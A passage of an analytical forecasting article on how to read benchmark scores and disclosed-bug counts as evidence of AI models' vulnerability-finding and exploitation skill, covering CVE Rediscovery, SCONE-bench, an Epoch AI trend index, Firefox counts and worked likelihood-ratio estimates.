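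Scores on a newer test apparently still have some room to rise. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on "CVE Rediscovery" of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2, 81.3% for Opus 5.5 and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. If the test uses known vulnerabilities, as its name suggests, newer models could score higher just because their training data is more recent.

Researchers can keep models from relying on remembered bugs by using only bugs that became public after every model's training ended. Cheng and colleagues did this for SCONE-bench, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But only 12 attacks were recent enough to use. Scoring by money also gives most of the weight to a few contracts that hold a lot of it, so a model can take 75% more money without exploiting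 75% more flaws.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined the benchmarks from its June review into an index and compared each model with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached in April a level that the trend would have reached around November, so it was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

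An index like this avoids most of the problems with field counts, since each benchmark has fixed tasks and the bugs one model finds are still there for the next. But it mainly measures skill at exploiting bugs, and the table of OSS-Fuzz and Firefox scores shows how much that can differ from skill at finding them. Opus 5 causes crashes about as often as Mythos Preview but builds fewer working exploits. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, the exploit rate in the Firefox test rose from 71% to 98%, while the crash rate on the OSS-Fuzz subset hardly changed. A forecaster who expects 7 months' extra progress in the number of bugs found is assuming that the two skills improve together.

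The version of a model also matters. According to Epoch AI, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in security skills, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Mozilla credits its 271 Firefox bugs to an early version of Mythos Preview. If that was the weaker checkpoint, the Firefox count and the "7 months" refer to different versions of the model.

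### What forecasters can do in the meantime

Until someone runs a controlled experiment, forecasters have to rely on existing counts. A count is evidence for a better model only to the extent that it would be more likely with a better model than with the same model and more effort. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much a forecaster should change the odds that the model is better.

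*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high and critical vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Some of these organizations' code had probably never been searched thoroughly, so the extra searching funded by the Glasswing credits could explain the rise just as well as a better model could.

A similar rise in old bugs from heavily searched code is harder to explain by extra effort. The invented program has 100 bugs, with detection rates from 1 down to 0.0001 per run. After 100 runs and a round of fixes, another 100 runs by the same system should find about 7 bugs. Finding three times as many would take about 1,000 runs instead of 100. The table uses invented probabilities to show how a forecaster who starts at 50% might respond to a tripled count in each setting.

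| | Neglected programs | One heavily searched program |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed without a better model | 3 times | 10 times |
| Chance of the count with a better model | 40% | 20% |
| Chance with the same model and more effort | 40% | 4% |
| Ratio | 1 | 5 |
| New probability of a better model | 50% | 83% |

The higher ratio applies only if the earlier search was recent and the searchers were good at finding the same kinds of bugs. Forecasters should also count only old bugs where they can.

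Multiplying the ratios from several counts as if they were independent would be a mistake. The rises in Firefox, in the CVE list and among the Glasswing partners overlap, and the same surge in spending could have contributed to all of them. If three such counts each had a ratio of 2, multiplying them would give 8, but the correct combined ratio may be little more than 2.

For Firefox, a forecaster can also estimate the size of the improvement. The ratio of 12.3 is roughly the product of the factors for the model, the harness and the effort. Suppose the forecaster's best guess, before seeing the counts, is that each factor is 2. The OSS-Fuzz ratio makes this reasonable for the model, but the other two values are little more than guesses. The expected ratio is then 8, and the actual ratio is 1.54 times that. If the forecaster is equally unsure about all three factors on a logarithmic scale,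 each estimate should be raised by the same factor, the cube root of 1.54, or about 1.15. The estimate for the model rises from 2 to only 2.3.

If "unsure" means that one standard deviation is half or double the guess for each factor, the 90% range for the model's factor is about 0.9 to 5.9. The range was 0.6 to 6.3 before taking the twelvefold count into account, so the count hardly narrows it.

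Forecasters should say in advance what would change such an estimate. This one depends on how much effort went into Mozilla's search. The estimate for the model would fall to about 1.4 if Mozilla disclosed that it had put in six times as much effort as Anthropic, and rise to about 5 if it had put in half as much.

Mozilla could learn even more by rerunning Opus 4.6 in the same pipeline, with the same budget, on the version of Firefox that Mythos Preview searched. The fixes are public now, but Opus 4.6 came out before them and can't have learned them in training. If Opus 4.6 found 135 bugs, Mythos Preview would be about twice as productive in that pipeline, and if it found 27, about ten times.
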